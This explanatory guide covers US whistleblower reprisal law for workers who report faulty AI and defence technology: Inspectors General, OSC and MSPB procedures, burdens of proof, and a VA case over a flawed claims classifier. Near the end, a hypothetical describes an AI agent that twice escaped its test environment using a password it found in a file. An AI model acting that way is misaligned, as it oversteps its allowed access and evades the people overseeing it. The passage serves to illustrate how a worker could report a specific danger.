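# Whistleblower protection for AI and defence-technology workers in the US government: reprisal complaints and Inspectors General

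## What is a reprisal complaint, and what can an Inspector General do about it?

Under US federal law, a reprisal complaint is a worker's formal allegation that someone with power over their job took action against them for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The worker's report is a protected disclosure if its content and recipient meet the conditions of a whistleblower statute. Congress has passed several such statutes, each for a different kind of worker. They apply to someone testing a machine-learning model for the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) much as they do to a warehouse guard. In defence cases, the complaint often goes to an Inspector General (IG), the official who heads an agency's internal watchdog office.

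Suppose an engineer tests software that picks out vehicles in drone footage for the military. The specification requires nine correct identifications out of ten, but the software makes only six in her tests. She sends a written report of the results to the official who oversees the project. Three weeks later, her manager takes her off the project. Her pay stays the same, but she now writes documentation for an unrelated product, and she believes she was moved because of her report.

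### Was she right, and did the manager punish her?

A reprisal complaint is about the manager's conduct, and the quality of the software is a separate matter. The engineer will want to prove that she was right, and her file will be full of test data, but the reprisal investigator will care more about emails, dates and staffing plans.

A federal civilian employee's report doesn't have to be right to be protected. The test in the U.S. Code is whether a disinterested observer, with the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed wrongdoing or danger of a listed kind. Suppose an employee tests some software and reports that it is unsafe, and her manager moves her because of the report. Half of the test footage then turns out to be wrongly labelled, and the software works well. If she had no ready way of knowing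 about the labels, her report can still qualify, and the move can still be reprisal. Under the same section, a bad motive, such as disliking the manager, doesn't disqualify her report either. But if the manager signed the order to move her a month before she ran the tests, she has no reprisal complaint about the move, even if the software is as bad as she reported.

So a worker can win a reprisal case while the software stays in use. For service members, the U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* requires an IG who receives a reprisal allegation to also investigate the original wrongdoing separately if nobody has done so, or if the IG finds the earlier investigation biased or inadequate. The U.S. Code section on defence contractors' employees has no such requirement, so a contractor's engineer who wants someone to examine the software should probably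 file a separate complaint about it.

Removing a worker from a project can be reprisal even if she keeps her job. For civilian employees, the list of personnel actions includes reassignments, performance evaluations, orders to undergo psychiatric testing, and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". The contractor statute forbids an employer to discharge, demote or "otherwise" discriminate against a worker.

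The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* page includes a real complaint roughly like this one. It alleged that the manufacturer Honeywell had directed a subcontractor to remove someone from a defence contract after that person told Honeywell officials about neglected security duties and falsified time, among other things. The office released its report on the case in April 2025. Another reprisal report from that year concerned the management of a tavern on an Air Force base. The cases on the page run from December 2024 to June 2025 and, going by the office's summaries, none is about an AI system, so the facts of the engineer's complaint would be unfamiliar to the investigators.

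### What an Inspector General is

Congress created the modern Inspector General's office in the Inspector General Act of 1978, which is now chapter 4 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* describes "independent and objective units" that audit and investigate an agency's programmes, work to prevent and detect fraud and abuse, and keep the agency head and Congress informed about problems. Each unit is called an Office of Inspector General (OIG), such as the DoD OIG.

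An Inspector General (IG) is in a slightly awkward position because the office is part of the agency it oversees. The President appoints the IG of a major department with the Senate's consent. By statute, the choice must be based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation, without regard to political affiliation. Within the agency, only the head, or the next officer down if the head delegates the task, has general supervision of the IG. Generally, neither may stop the IG from opening or finishing an investigation. Active and reserve members of the armed forces cannot serve as the DoD IG. At some smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the IG.

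The President can also remove an IG, and the Act does not list permitted grounds. It does require the President to give both houses of Congress "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before the removal (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Until amendments of December 2022, it required only "reasons". The notice gives Congress time to object but no power to veto the removal. In January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen IGs, including DoD's, without giving this notice. The 2022 amendments also restrict who can fill in when an IG dies, resigns or cannot serve. Normally the IG's first assistant does. The President may pick someone else, but only a sufficiently senior person who has worked in an IG's office for at least 90 days of the preceding year, and only after explaining the choice to Congress.

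Workers usually submit complaints through the DoD Hotline. Administrative Investigations, a unit of the DoD OIG, runs the hotline and either investigates reprisal complaints itself or oversees other DoD investigators who do. The office shortens the unit's name to "AI", which can mislead anyone searching its website for artificial intelligence. The unit also handles "restriction" cases, in which someone tries to stop a service member from contacting an IG or a member of Congress, and it offers voluntary dispute resolution. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Department of Defense Whistleblower Program*, a page archived in 2016, lists service members, contractor employees, and staff of "nonappropriated fund" operations as the groups whose reprisal complaints the office's investigators handle.

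Under the U.S. Code section on employee complaints, an IG may not disclose a complaining employee's identity without the employee's consent, unless the IG decides that disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. This may offer little protection in a case like the engineer's, since perhaps only one person ran the tests. Most IGs must also designate a Whistleblower Protection Coordinator, who explains rights and deadlines to employees but may not act as their lawyer or advocate.

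### What the office can and cannot do

An IG's strongest power is access to its agency's records. The U.S. Code section on IG powers gives the office timely access to all agency records that relate to the programmes it oversees, even if another law would restrict it, unless that law expressly names the IG and limits its access. In the engineer's case, this would include the test results, the contract file and the manager's official email. The IG can also subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The IG can take sworn statements, hire staff, and open any investigation of the agency's programmes that it judges "necessary or desirable". If officials unreasonably refuse to provide information, the IG reports the refusal to the agency head and, since the 2022 amendments, must notify Congress if the information is still missing 30 days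 later.

DoD is a partial exception, which matters for military AI. The Secretary of Defense has authority over any DoD IG investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain national-security criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary may block such an investigation on finding this necessary to preserve national security interests. The IG must then tell the congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary must send them reasons within a further 30. Test records for a targeting tool could plausibly fall into one of those categories, though an ordinary dispute over why a manager reassigned someone often won't require access to those records.

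The IG can investigate, report and make recommendations, but it cannot order a remedy, such as putting the engineer back on the project or making someone pay her. If she works for a defence contractor, the IG's report goes to the head of the agency, who decides whether to order the company to reinstate her with compensation, including back pay, and to cover her legal costs. If she is in uniform, the secretary of her military department decides on corrective or disciplinary action. A finding in her favour (the offices call such an allegation "substantiated") is valuable evidence for whoever makes that decision.

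Other bodies have some powers that an IG lacks. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency, investigates reprisal against most federal civilian employees. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a tribunal, decides those employees' appeals and can order an agency to undo a reprisal. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examines how agencies and programmes perform. A contractor's employee may make a protected disclosure to it. Congressional committees, such as the two Armed Services committees, can question officials and hold hearings but do not decide individual complaints.

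### The five categories

A complaint gets nowhere unless the original report was about the right kind of thing. Most of the federal statutes use the same five categories, with small differences in wording:

- A violation of law, rule or regulation. For civilian employees, "any" violation is enough.
- Gross mismanagement. The MSPB has read this as a management action or failure to act that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to carry out its mission.
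- A gross waste of funds, meaning spending that is more than debatable and far out of proportion to the benefit the government could reasonably expect.
- An abuse of authority. The DoD contractor statute defines it as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with DoD's mission or with the successful performance of a contract or grant.
- A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as opposed to a general worry that something might go wrong.

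A disappointing accuracy score does not automatically fall into any of these categories. If the engineer works for a contractor, disclosures in the first four categories must relate to a contract, a grant or agency funds, but those in the danger category need not. The list for service members also includes threats by military or federal personnel to kill or seriously injure people or to damage property.

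The civilian list covers only "gross" mismanagement, but an IG may receive and investigate an employee's hotline complaint of plain "mismanagement". The Inspector General Act separately forbids managers to punish an employee for complaining to an IG, unless the employee knew that the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true.

### Two standards of proof

The engineer has to prove her part of the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The MSPB's rule, reproduced in Casemine's *Burden and degree of proof* (2016), requires her to show to this standard that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the action against her. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines a contributing factor as any disclosure that affects the agency's decision, so the test report would count even if it was the weakest of three reasons the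 manager had for moving her.

Managers rarely write down that they are retaliating, so the statute, as published by GovInfo, lets an employee rely on circumstantial evidence. The employee can show that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards that a reasonable person could connect the two. A manager who read the engineer's report and moved her three weeks later fits that description well.

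The employer can still win, but it now carries the heavier burden. It must show by clear and convincing evidence, meaning proof strong enough to produce a firm belief, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The manager's recollection that he had already been meaning to move her would probably fall short, but a signed staffing plan from before the tests would be much stronger evidence.

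Congress applied the same burdens of proof to reprisal complaints by defence contractors' employees, and the IG must use them when investigating, as must the agency head and the courts when deciding a case. The 2024 text of the service members' statute has no equivalent clause.

### Which statute covers which worker

The engineer's employer determines which statute applies and where she can complain. If she works for an AI company that holds a DoD contract, she is a contractor's employee. A parallel statute, *41 USC 4712* (2025), covers employees of most other agencies' contractors. It began in 2013 as a pilot programme but is no longer one.

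An analyst who studies drone footage at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is outside the ordinary civil service statute, even though the agency is part of the Department of Defense. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* covers her instead, along with staff of the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several others. *Selected Excerpts*, a compilation from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows that this law also covers those agencies' contractor employees. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has separate rules.

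None of these statutes covers an engineer at a private AI company that has no government contract or grant. Her protection depends on what she reports and where she works.

| Worker | Main statute | Who receives the reprisal complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian employee | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | OSC |
| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | An IG, at DoD or in the military services |
| Contractor employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 (DoD and NASA); 41 U.S.C. 4712 (most other agencies) | The contracting agency's IG; for DoD contracts, the DoD OIG |
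| Intelligence employee | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The employing agency's IG |
| Private AI company employee, no government contract or grant | Varies with the subject; for fraud at a publicly traded company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Department of Labor, under Sarbanes-Oxley |

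## Is a warning about a faulty or unsafe AI system legally protected?

These federal statutes protect a warning about an AI system only if it fits one of the five categories, because none of them has a category for AI safety. The list for civilian employees, as quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Rough v. DVA* (2025), names no technology. (The Federal Circuit is the appeals court that reviews many MSPB decisions, and DVA is the Department of Veterans Affairs.) The lists for service members, contractors' employees and intelligence staff don't mention AI either. Some newer laws do mention AI, but they mostly concern private AI developers.

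So to be protected, a worker who reports that a model is unsafe has to connect the fault to something on the list, such as a broken rule or a danger to particular people. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled on a former government technologist's attempt to do this, in a case about an AI tool that apparently made veterans wait longer for their benefits.

### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

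*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, tried to speed up its decisions with AI. In October 2020 a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist hired from outside government for a limited term, joined the VA to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The VA was counting on the Claims Attribute Application Programming Interface (CAAPI), a tool that used a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories). It expected CAAPI to cut decision times by three to five days and save $1.5 million in direct labour costs.

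The fellow tested CAAPI and found that it made wrong predictions. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that his first dataset did not support the claimed gains. A larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, showed that the tool slowed processing by 5 days on average, and by 9 weeks for complicated submissions. The average was 8 to 10 days worse than the VA had promised.

In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval. The VA then repackaged CAAPI as a new version with the same classifier and put it back into production. In May he took the matter to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool, acknowledging that the model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July 2021. His performance rating was "Fully Successful".

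### What the court decided

The MSPB dismissed the fellow's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the VA had punished him. An employee who brings this kind of appeal must first take the complaint to OSC. The employee must then make "nonfrivolous allegations" of a protected disclosure that was a contributing factor in the agency's action, a threshold the Merit Systems Protection Board (2020) described in another employee's case. Under the Board's regulations, such an allegation has to be plausible on its face and more than a bare conclusion. The employee doesn't have to prove it yet, and in *Hessami v. MSPB* (2020) the Federal Circuit held that the Board may not weigh the agency's evidence against it at this stage.

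A Federal Circuit panel revived the fellow's case on 22 September 2026 (Lyskawa, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Revives VA Fellow's AI Whistleblower Claim*). According to Santiago, the court found his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported" and rejected the idea that they were "vague, conclusory or facially insufficient". This suggests the Board had thought his allegations of gross mismanagement too thin, or too much like an ordinary argument about whether a tool was worth using. The court found it plausible, given how many claims the VA handles, that running an unmodified tool on live claims was a serious error "not debatable among reasonable people".

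The order of events mattered as well as his numbers. He alleged that the VA relaunched the same classifier, CAAPI, after he had reported that it didn't work. If the VA had instead withdrawn the tool a week after reading his analysis, the episode could reasonably have been defended as a failed experiment. According to a concurring opinion, which makes a similar distinction, the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog of claims, but the agency "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

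The ruling settles only that the MSPB has jurisdiction. The fellow still has to prove that he made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to his removal. The timing helps him, since within about two months of hearing his complaint, the chief technology officer recommended ending his contract. His rating would also make it awkward for the VA to blame his performance. But the VA can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. It might argue that it had no more work for him once it gave up on the tool.

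Some employees lose at that later stage. In *Ahmad v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, a VA employee proved to the Merit Systems Protection Board that his disclosures had contributed to his dismissal during his probationary period. The Board also found that the medical centre's director had some motive to retaliate. The employee still lost because the VA proved that it would have dismissed him without the disclosures.

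Other cases are dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. In *Abhijit Kulkarni v. MSPB* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld such a dismissal against two VA doctors who gave medical opinions on disability claims. They had raised concerns about their colleagues' competence, gross mismanagement and dangers to public health, among other things. A worker can evidently raise the kinds of concerns the statute lists and still not get a hearing on them. The Board can also make mistakes by overlooking disclosures. Whistleblower Network News' *Appellate court sides with VA whistleblower in overruling MSPB decision* describes a May 2021 ruling against an MSPB judge who had failed to account for some of a VA employee's disclosures. Listing and dating each report separately probably helps.

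Most DoD civilians come under the same statute as the fellow, so the ruling is directly useful to them. It doesn't directly govern an IG's investigation of a complaint from a service member or contractor employee, but the categories are similar enough that an investigator would have good reason to consult the ruling.

### A belief that an outsider could share

The disinterested-observer test applies to all five categories and comes from *Lachance v. White*, a 1999 Federal Circuit decision. John White, a civilian education official in the Air Force, had criticised new quality standards for college courses on military bases as burdensome and counterproductive, and the Air Force moved him out of his job. The MSPB sided with White, but the court sent the case back. It held that an employee's own perspective isn't enough, even if other employees share it.

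For AI workers, this means a letter signed by fifty engineers who distrust a model may count for less than one engineer's test results. The letter is mostly evidence that the engineers are worried, whereas an outsider can look at the test results, see how she got them and decide whether they support her conclusion.

In 2012 Congress wrote the test into the statute. In the 1999 ruling, the court had also presumed that officials do their jobs properly unless the employee offers "irrefragable" proof, meaning proof that nobody could dispute. Congress let employees overcome that presumption with substantial evidence, a far lower standard.

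Facts that an employee could readily have found can count against her. Suppose the developer fixed a fault in version 2 of some software and put the release notes on the project's shared drive. An engineer who keeps reporting version 1's error rate as current will struggle to show that her belief was reasonable.

A tester's report can be protected even though finding faults is her job. The statute does not exclude a report on the grounds that the employee made it orally, to her own supervisor or in the normal course of her duties. Employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal for the disclosure. In *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022), the MSPB confirmed that this extra burden applies only to that group. A software tester is probably outside the group because she looks for faults in software,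 though an agency could argue that someone hired to audit its compliance with AI rules belongs in it.

### Gross mismanagement and ordinary disagreement

A serious risk to the agency's mission isn't always enough to show gross mismanagement. When White's case returned to the Federal Circuit in 2004, the court held that an employee challenging a lawful agency policy must also disclose errors so serious that reasonable people could not debate whether the agency had erred. White lost because people could reasonably disagree about the education standards.

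Many arguments about AI are debatable in this way. Competent engineers disagree about whether 85% accuracy is good enough for a first release, or whether a human reviewer will catch the remaining mistakes. The VA fellow could overcome this problem because, by his figures, CAAPI was doing the opposite of what the VA wanted.

In July 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) quoted Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, as saying that some VA employees say claims-processing technologies are producing incorrect information. An employee who reported only that would have a weaker case than the fellow's. She would need to show how often the errors occur and how they affect claims. Her case would be much stronger if managers had kept using the tool after seeing her evidence.

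The statute also expressly excludes communications "concerning policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication shows wrongdoing or danger in one of the five categories. A Merit Systems Protection Board order refers to disclosures that apparently failed because they were "mere disagreement" with an agency's decision to abolish the employee's position.

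Suppose DoD decides to use AI to recommend targets. An employee who writes that machines should never do this is disagreeing with a policy, so the exclusion probably applies. A colleague who reports that the software DoD chose labels ambulances as troop carriers is also criticising the policy's consequences, but he has information about a danger, so the exception applies. Someone who wants to raise both concerns would do well to report the labelling error first.

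### Substantial and specific danger

The leading case on warnings about danger involves Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parkland and some of the roads around Washington. In 2003 she told *The Washington Post* that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway with reduced patrols. The Department of the Interior fired her the next year.

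The MSPB at first asked whether her safety concerns were debatable among reasonable people. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test, because it belongs to gross mismanagement. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court found that her statement about the parkway was a protected disclosure. It considered three factors:

- How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
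- When the harm may occur. Harm in the immediate or near future makes a danger more specific, and distant harm makes it less so.
- What the harm would be. The more serious the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. The nature of the harm determines whether the danger is substantial, while likelihood and timing determine whether it is specific. So a worker who describes a catastrophe can still fail to meet the requirement if she can't say how it would come about or roughly when.

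The 2008 ruling helps people who test AI systems. A programme manager often has a reasonable argument for fielding imperfect software, and that argument may defeat a claim of gross mismanagement, but it doesn't defeat a claim of danger in the same way. A worker who has evidence of both should report both.

### Four examples

What follows is analysis. These are invented cases rather than decided ones, and each assumes that the worker is a federal civilian employee.

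Suppose DoD wants to use the engineer's drone-footage software as a targeting aid, though it got six identifications right out of ten instead of the required nine. At that rate, it would get about 400 of 1,000 vehicles wrong, where the specification allows 100. A small test can be enough to make her belief reasonable, because software that met the specification would get six or fewer right out of ten independent clips only about 1.3% of the time. She would have more trouble showing that her belief was reasonable if all ten clips came from the same foggy afternoon, because they might be poor evidence of how the software performs in clear weather.

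The strength of her case then depends on how people will use the software. If a unit plans to choose targets with it next month, and it mistakes civilian lorries for missile launchers, her disclosure of danger is strong because deadly harm is likely to happen soon. If a trained analyst checks every identification, harm is less likely, and she'd want evidence that analysts miss the errors. If the software is a prototype that nobody will use for three years, her report is weak as a warning of danger, since the developers have time to fix the fault.

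Protection may also depend on whose safety is at risk. The MSPB has accepted that danger to a limited number of government personnel can qualify, so a tool that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones fits fairly well. Whether "public health or safety" covers foreign civilians near a strike is less clear, so the engineer should also mention any risk to US troops. If her managers field the software unchanged after reading her results, she can also allege gross mismanagement, much as the VA fellow did.

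A worker who reports that her programme skipped a required test may have a stronger case than the engineer, even if the software works perfectly. Any violation of a rule is enough, so she only needs to identify the requirement and show that the programme ignored it, without having to predict an accident.

DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is a promising basis for a protected warning. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002), the MSPB suggested that a "rule" can include an authoritative standard of conduct, so a binding directive would be a good candidate. For major weapons programmes, a statute also generally bars full-rate production until initial operational testing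 is complete, but much military software isn't part of a programme of that size.

The hard part is finding a requirement that was in force at the time. Documents published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) include an agency email about new rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In April 2025, OMB replaced both of its earlier memos on federal AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18, with M-25-21 and M-25-22. An employee who complained that June that her agency had skipped a test required only by M-24-10 would have been relying on a rescinded memo, and she could easily have found that out.

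M-25-21 requires testing before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, but it exempts AI in national security systems, so it doesn't cover many military tools. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirement in writing. DoD can revise its own directives without Congress, so the worker should save the version that applied on the day of the skipped test. She should also find out whether anyone granted a waiver. If the requirement applied and nobody waived it, her case is probably the strongest of the four.

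In the next invented case, a federal analyst thinks a vendor lied about its product. The vendor told a military command that its model forecasts unrest with 85% accuracy. The analyst compares two years of forecasts with events and finds that the model does no better than assuming each month will resemble the last. If the vendor knew this and billed the government for a model sold on the 85% figure, it may have violated the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false claims for government money. The purchase might also be a gross waste of funds. If the vendor promised only "unmatched insight", the analyst has no measurable claim to test and can only argue that the command made a poor purchase. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands on its ability* (2026) raises a similar question about a real company that offered to predict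 global events, but this remains an allegation.

The analyst's difficulty is that the wrongdoer is a company, while the disinterested-observer test refers to the government's actions. In *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the MSPB reaffirmed that a disclosure about an outside body can qualify if it implicates the government's interests and good name. A disclosure about false figures in a sale to a military command should meet that standard. Her case is much stronger if she can show that an official renewed the contract after seeing the real figures.

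The analyst also has to choose the right law if her agency punishes her. The False Claims Act also bans retaliation, but a federal employee may not be able to use it against the government. Bloomberg Government's *VA Employee's Whistleblower Reprisal Claim Barred by Immunity* (2026) reports the case of Erik Sargent, who worked for the VA's healthcare system in Maine and alleged retaliation after he reported fraudulent overtime. In January 2026 the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit because Congress had not expressly waived the government's immunity from such claims. The analyst would do better to use the civil service statute.

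Finally, suppose an employee writes to her director that advanced AI will one day escape human control. Her warning is the weakest of the four, even if the fear is well founded. The harm she describes is so great that it could easily count as substantial, but it isn't specific, because she hasn't said which system would cause it, how or when. If she also recommends that DoD adopt AI more slowly, she is disagreeing with a policy as well.

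She could make the same worry a strong disclosure by tying it to one system. Suppose her logs show that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, twice left its test environment last week using a password it had found in a file. The programme office plans to connect the agent to a live supply network on Monday, without monitoring. From these facts, an outsider could see that a problem is fairly likely in the near future. She should still explain how it could hurt someone, for example by misdirecting a shipment of blood, because some errors don't endanger anyone's health. If a rule requires the monitoring, she should also cite it, because then she doesn't have to convince anyone of what the agent will do next.

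## Where do federal civilian employees and service members take a reprisal complaint?

Most federal civilian employees take a reprisal complaint to OSC and can then appeal to the MSPB, while service members take theirs to an IG. If a civilian data scientist and an Army captain are removed from a project after signing a warning about a targeting model, the data scientist can eventually get a hearing and, if she wins, an order against the agency. The captain depends on an IG's investigation and on what Army leaders then decide to do about it.

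### What a civilian can complain about

The reprisal rules for civilians are in paragraphs (b)(8) and (b)(9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302. Both forbid managers to take or withhold a personnel action, or threaten to do so, for a protected reason. The U.S. Code lists twelve kinds of personnel action, including appointments, promotions, discipline, decisions about awards, and the enforcement of a nondisclosure agreement. If a manager threatens to cancel the data scientist's bonus because of her report, he may have broken the law even if he later pays it.

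Paragraph (b)(8) protects a disclosure that fits one of the five categories. Paragraph (b)(9) protects an employee who uses an appeal or complaint procedure, testifies for a colleague, gives information to an IG or OSC, or refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation.

Information given to an IG doesn't have to fit the categories. In *Fisher v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the MSPB held that (b)(9) protects it whatever its content, as long as the employee hands it over lawfully. An employee with only a general fear that AI will escape human control probably wouldn't be protected for emailing her director about it, but she could be protected for sending the same email to the IG. That would protect her only against punishment for contacting the IG, so if she had sent both emails, her manager could still argue that he was reacting to the one to her director.

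Refusing an order is riskier than reporting it. Suppose a manager tells a data scientist to certify a test that nobody ran. She may refuse if signing would break a regulation. But the part of the statute that covers refusals doesn't mention reasonable belief, so she may have no protection if she has misread the regulation.

### From OSC to the MSPB

The data scientist files first with OSC. She has no short deadline, but OSC may drop a complaint if she knew about the reprisal more than three years before filing. She should list every disclosure and every action against her, because the MSPB will later consider only what she raised with OSC. The MSPB's *Case Report* (2025), a staff summary of recent rulings, describes an employee who lost in the Federal Circuit in October 2025 because they had not first taken the subject of the appeal to OSC.

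If OSC thinks the complaint has merit, it can press the agency to remedy the reprisal. It can also ask an MSPB member to suspend the action for 45 days while it investigates, and it can bring its own case before the Board. When it does, it may ask the Board to discipline the manager, which the employee cannot do in her own appeal.

The employee can bring her own appeal to the MSPB, called an individual right of action appeal, once OSC closes the complaint or 120 days pass without OSC telling her that it will seek a remedy for her. After a closure, she generally has 65 days from the date of OSC's notice to file. In one case the MSPB summarised, an employee missed this deadline and blamed a locked email account, but the court held that the filing period began when OSC's email arrived, whether or not he could read it. The MSPB doesn't count OSC's decision to close a complaint against the employee.

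An administrative judge at the MSPB first checks whether the allegations are plausible enough to give the Board jurisdiction, which was the question in the Veterans Affairs case. If they are, the data scientist is entitled to a hearing, where she has to prove her part of the case. A written record helps. In *Rough v. DVA*, the Federal Circuit upheld the employee's loss because the Board had disbelieved her uncorroborated testimony that she told a union representative about the wrongdoing.

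The judge then asks whether the agency would have done the same thing anyway, and weighs:

- how strong the agency's reasons were;
- how much motive its officials had to retaliate;
- how the agency treated similar employees who had not reported anything.

The comparison with similar employees is difficult to make for AI staff, since an office may have only one person who tests models. In October 2025 the Federal Circuit held that the Board should not have counted this factor in an agency's favour when the agency offered no evidence about comparable employees. The employee still lost because the agency's other evidence was strong enough.

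If the data scientist wins, the Board can order the agency to put her as nearly as possible in the position she would have held without the reprisal. It can also award back pay, legal and medical costs, and compensatory damages.

Either side can ask the Board's members to review the judge's decision. If nobody does within 35 days, the decision becomes final. The employee can then appeal to the Federal Circuit or a regional appeals court, normally within 60 days. The court doesn't hear the witnesses again, and it accepts the Board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The MSPB's summary covers eleven court decisions on reprisal appeals from seven weeks of autumn 2025. The employee lost all eleven, and in five the agency had shown that it would have acted anyway. These cases are weak evidence about reprisal complaints in general, because agencies can rarely appeal, so nearly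 everyone who reaches court has already lost at the Board.

Employees with full civil service rights can take a quicker route, appealing directly to the MSPB, if their agency fires them, demotes them or suspends them for more than 14 days. They usually have 30 days to file the appeal and can raise reprisal as a defence. The agency then has to justify the punishment as well as answer the reprisal claim. Some employees in unions can file a grievance instead. In general, an employee can use only one of these options, and the first one they file under counts as their choice.

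### When a civilian goes to an Inspector General instead

Many IG offices accept reprisal complaints from civil servants. *Whistleblower Protection*, a page from the Department of Agriculture's OIG, lists the office's hotline among the contacts for employees who believe they have suffered retaliation. But an IG may decline to investigate and instead refer the employee to OSC, as the DoD OIG normally does with ordinary civil servants.

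Even if the IG substantiates the complaint, the employee still has to go to OSC before bringing an individual appeal, because a complaint to an IG doesn't count as a complaint to OSC. An IG complaint probably doesn't extend any deadlines either. The employee with the locked email account had also filed a discrimination complaint, and the court refused to give him extra time because of it.

The data scientist would probably do best to send the evidence about the model to the IG and the reprisal complaint to OSC. The IG's findings could later help her at a hearing. OSC also has a separate procedure for the original warning. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing or danger, it must send the warning to the agency head, who has to investigate and report back.

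### Service members

For service members, 10 U.S.C. 1034 protects any lawful communication to an Inspector General or a Member of Congress. A warning to a commander is protected only if it fits one of the categories listed in the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* explains that the statute also protects a service member whose superiors punish him because they wrongly think he complained. The prohibited actions include a retaliatory investigation and a significant change of duties that doesn't suit the member's rank.

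The captain should file within a year of learning about the action against him, though an IG can choose to accept a later complaint. He can file with the DoD OIG or with the IG of his own service. A service IG who receives a reprisal complaint must notify the DoD OIG, which can take the case over or leave it with the service and review the result. The investigating IG must be outside the immediate chain of command of both the captain and the officer he accuses, or at least one organisation higher in that chain.

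In a recent case, an Army Reserve colonel lost some duties, much as the captain did. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025), a press release, describes the case. The colonel helped with a seminar for senior leaders at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and had communicated with Members of Congress. A civilian DoD employee showed hostility about those communications and unduly influenced another Army colonel to release the reservist from the seminar. The DoD OIG substantiated the complaint and recommended that the Secretary of the Army consider remedying the removal and acting on the civilian's conduct.

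The civilian in that case seems to have had influence over the decision without the formal power to make it. Formal power matters less under the military statute, which forbids reprisal by any "person", than under 5 U.S.C. 2302, which applies to employees with authority to take, direct, recommend or approve the action.

After receiving an IG's report, the secretary of the military department has 30 days to decide whether reprisal occurred and what to do about it. If the secretary decides that a correction is appropriate but can't make it directly, officials must help the service member apply to a Board for Correction of Military Records, a panel of civilians that can, for example, remove a bad evaluation from an officer's file. The board decides whether to hold a hearing. A service member who disagrees with the outcome can ask the Secretary of Defense to review it. Courts can review a correction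 board's decision, but they have held that the reprisal statute itself gives service members no right to sue.

### Probationers, fixed-term technologists and fellows

Many AI specialists in federal agencies are recent hires or work on limited terms. The civilian statute gives them the same protection against reprisal as permanent staff. The statute also covers most jobs in the excepted service, the part of the civil service with its own hiring rules, through which agencies hire many technologists. Agencies must tell new employees about their rights, including their rights during probation, within 180 days of hiring them.

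A probationary employee usually can't appeal a dismissal directly to the Merit Systems Protection Board, so she has to go through the Office of Special Counsel. The agency doesn't have to defend the dismissal unless she first proves that a protected disclosure contributed to it. In the excepted service, most employees who aren't veterans need two years of continuous service to gain full appeal rights. Someone on a temporary appointment of two years or less doesn't gain them.

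An executive order of April 2025 made it easier to dismiss probationary employees. Their employment now ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them would advance the public interest, so a manager may be able to punish someone by doing nothing. The employee can still allege reprisal, because the statute also covers a failure to act. The lack of a record might help her, since the agency would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have let her go anyway.

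Agencies do sometimes have that evidence. Fed Circuit Blog reproduces the opening of the court's opinion in *Howard v. Department of Defense*, about a laboratory scientist whom DoD dismissed from a military hospital's blood bank during her probation. She had complained that she could not take meal breaks. The Board agreed that her complaints were protected and had contributed to her dismissal, but she lost because DoD proved that it would have dismissed her anyway for her conduct and performance.

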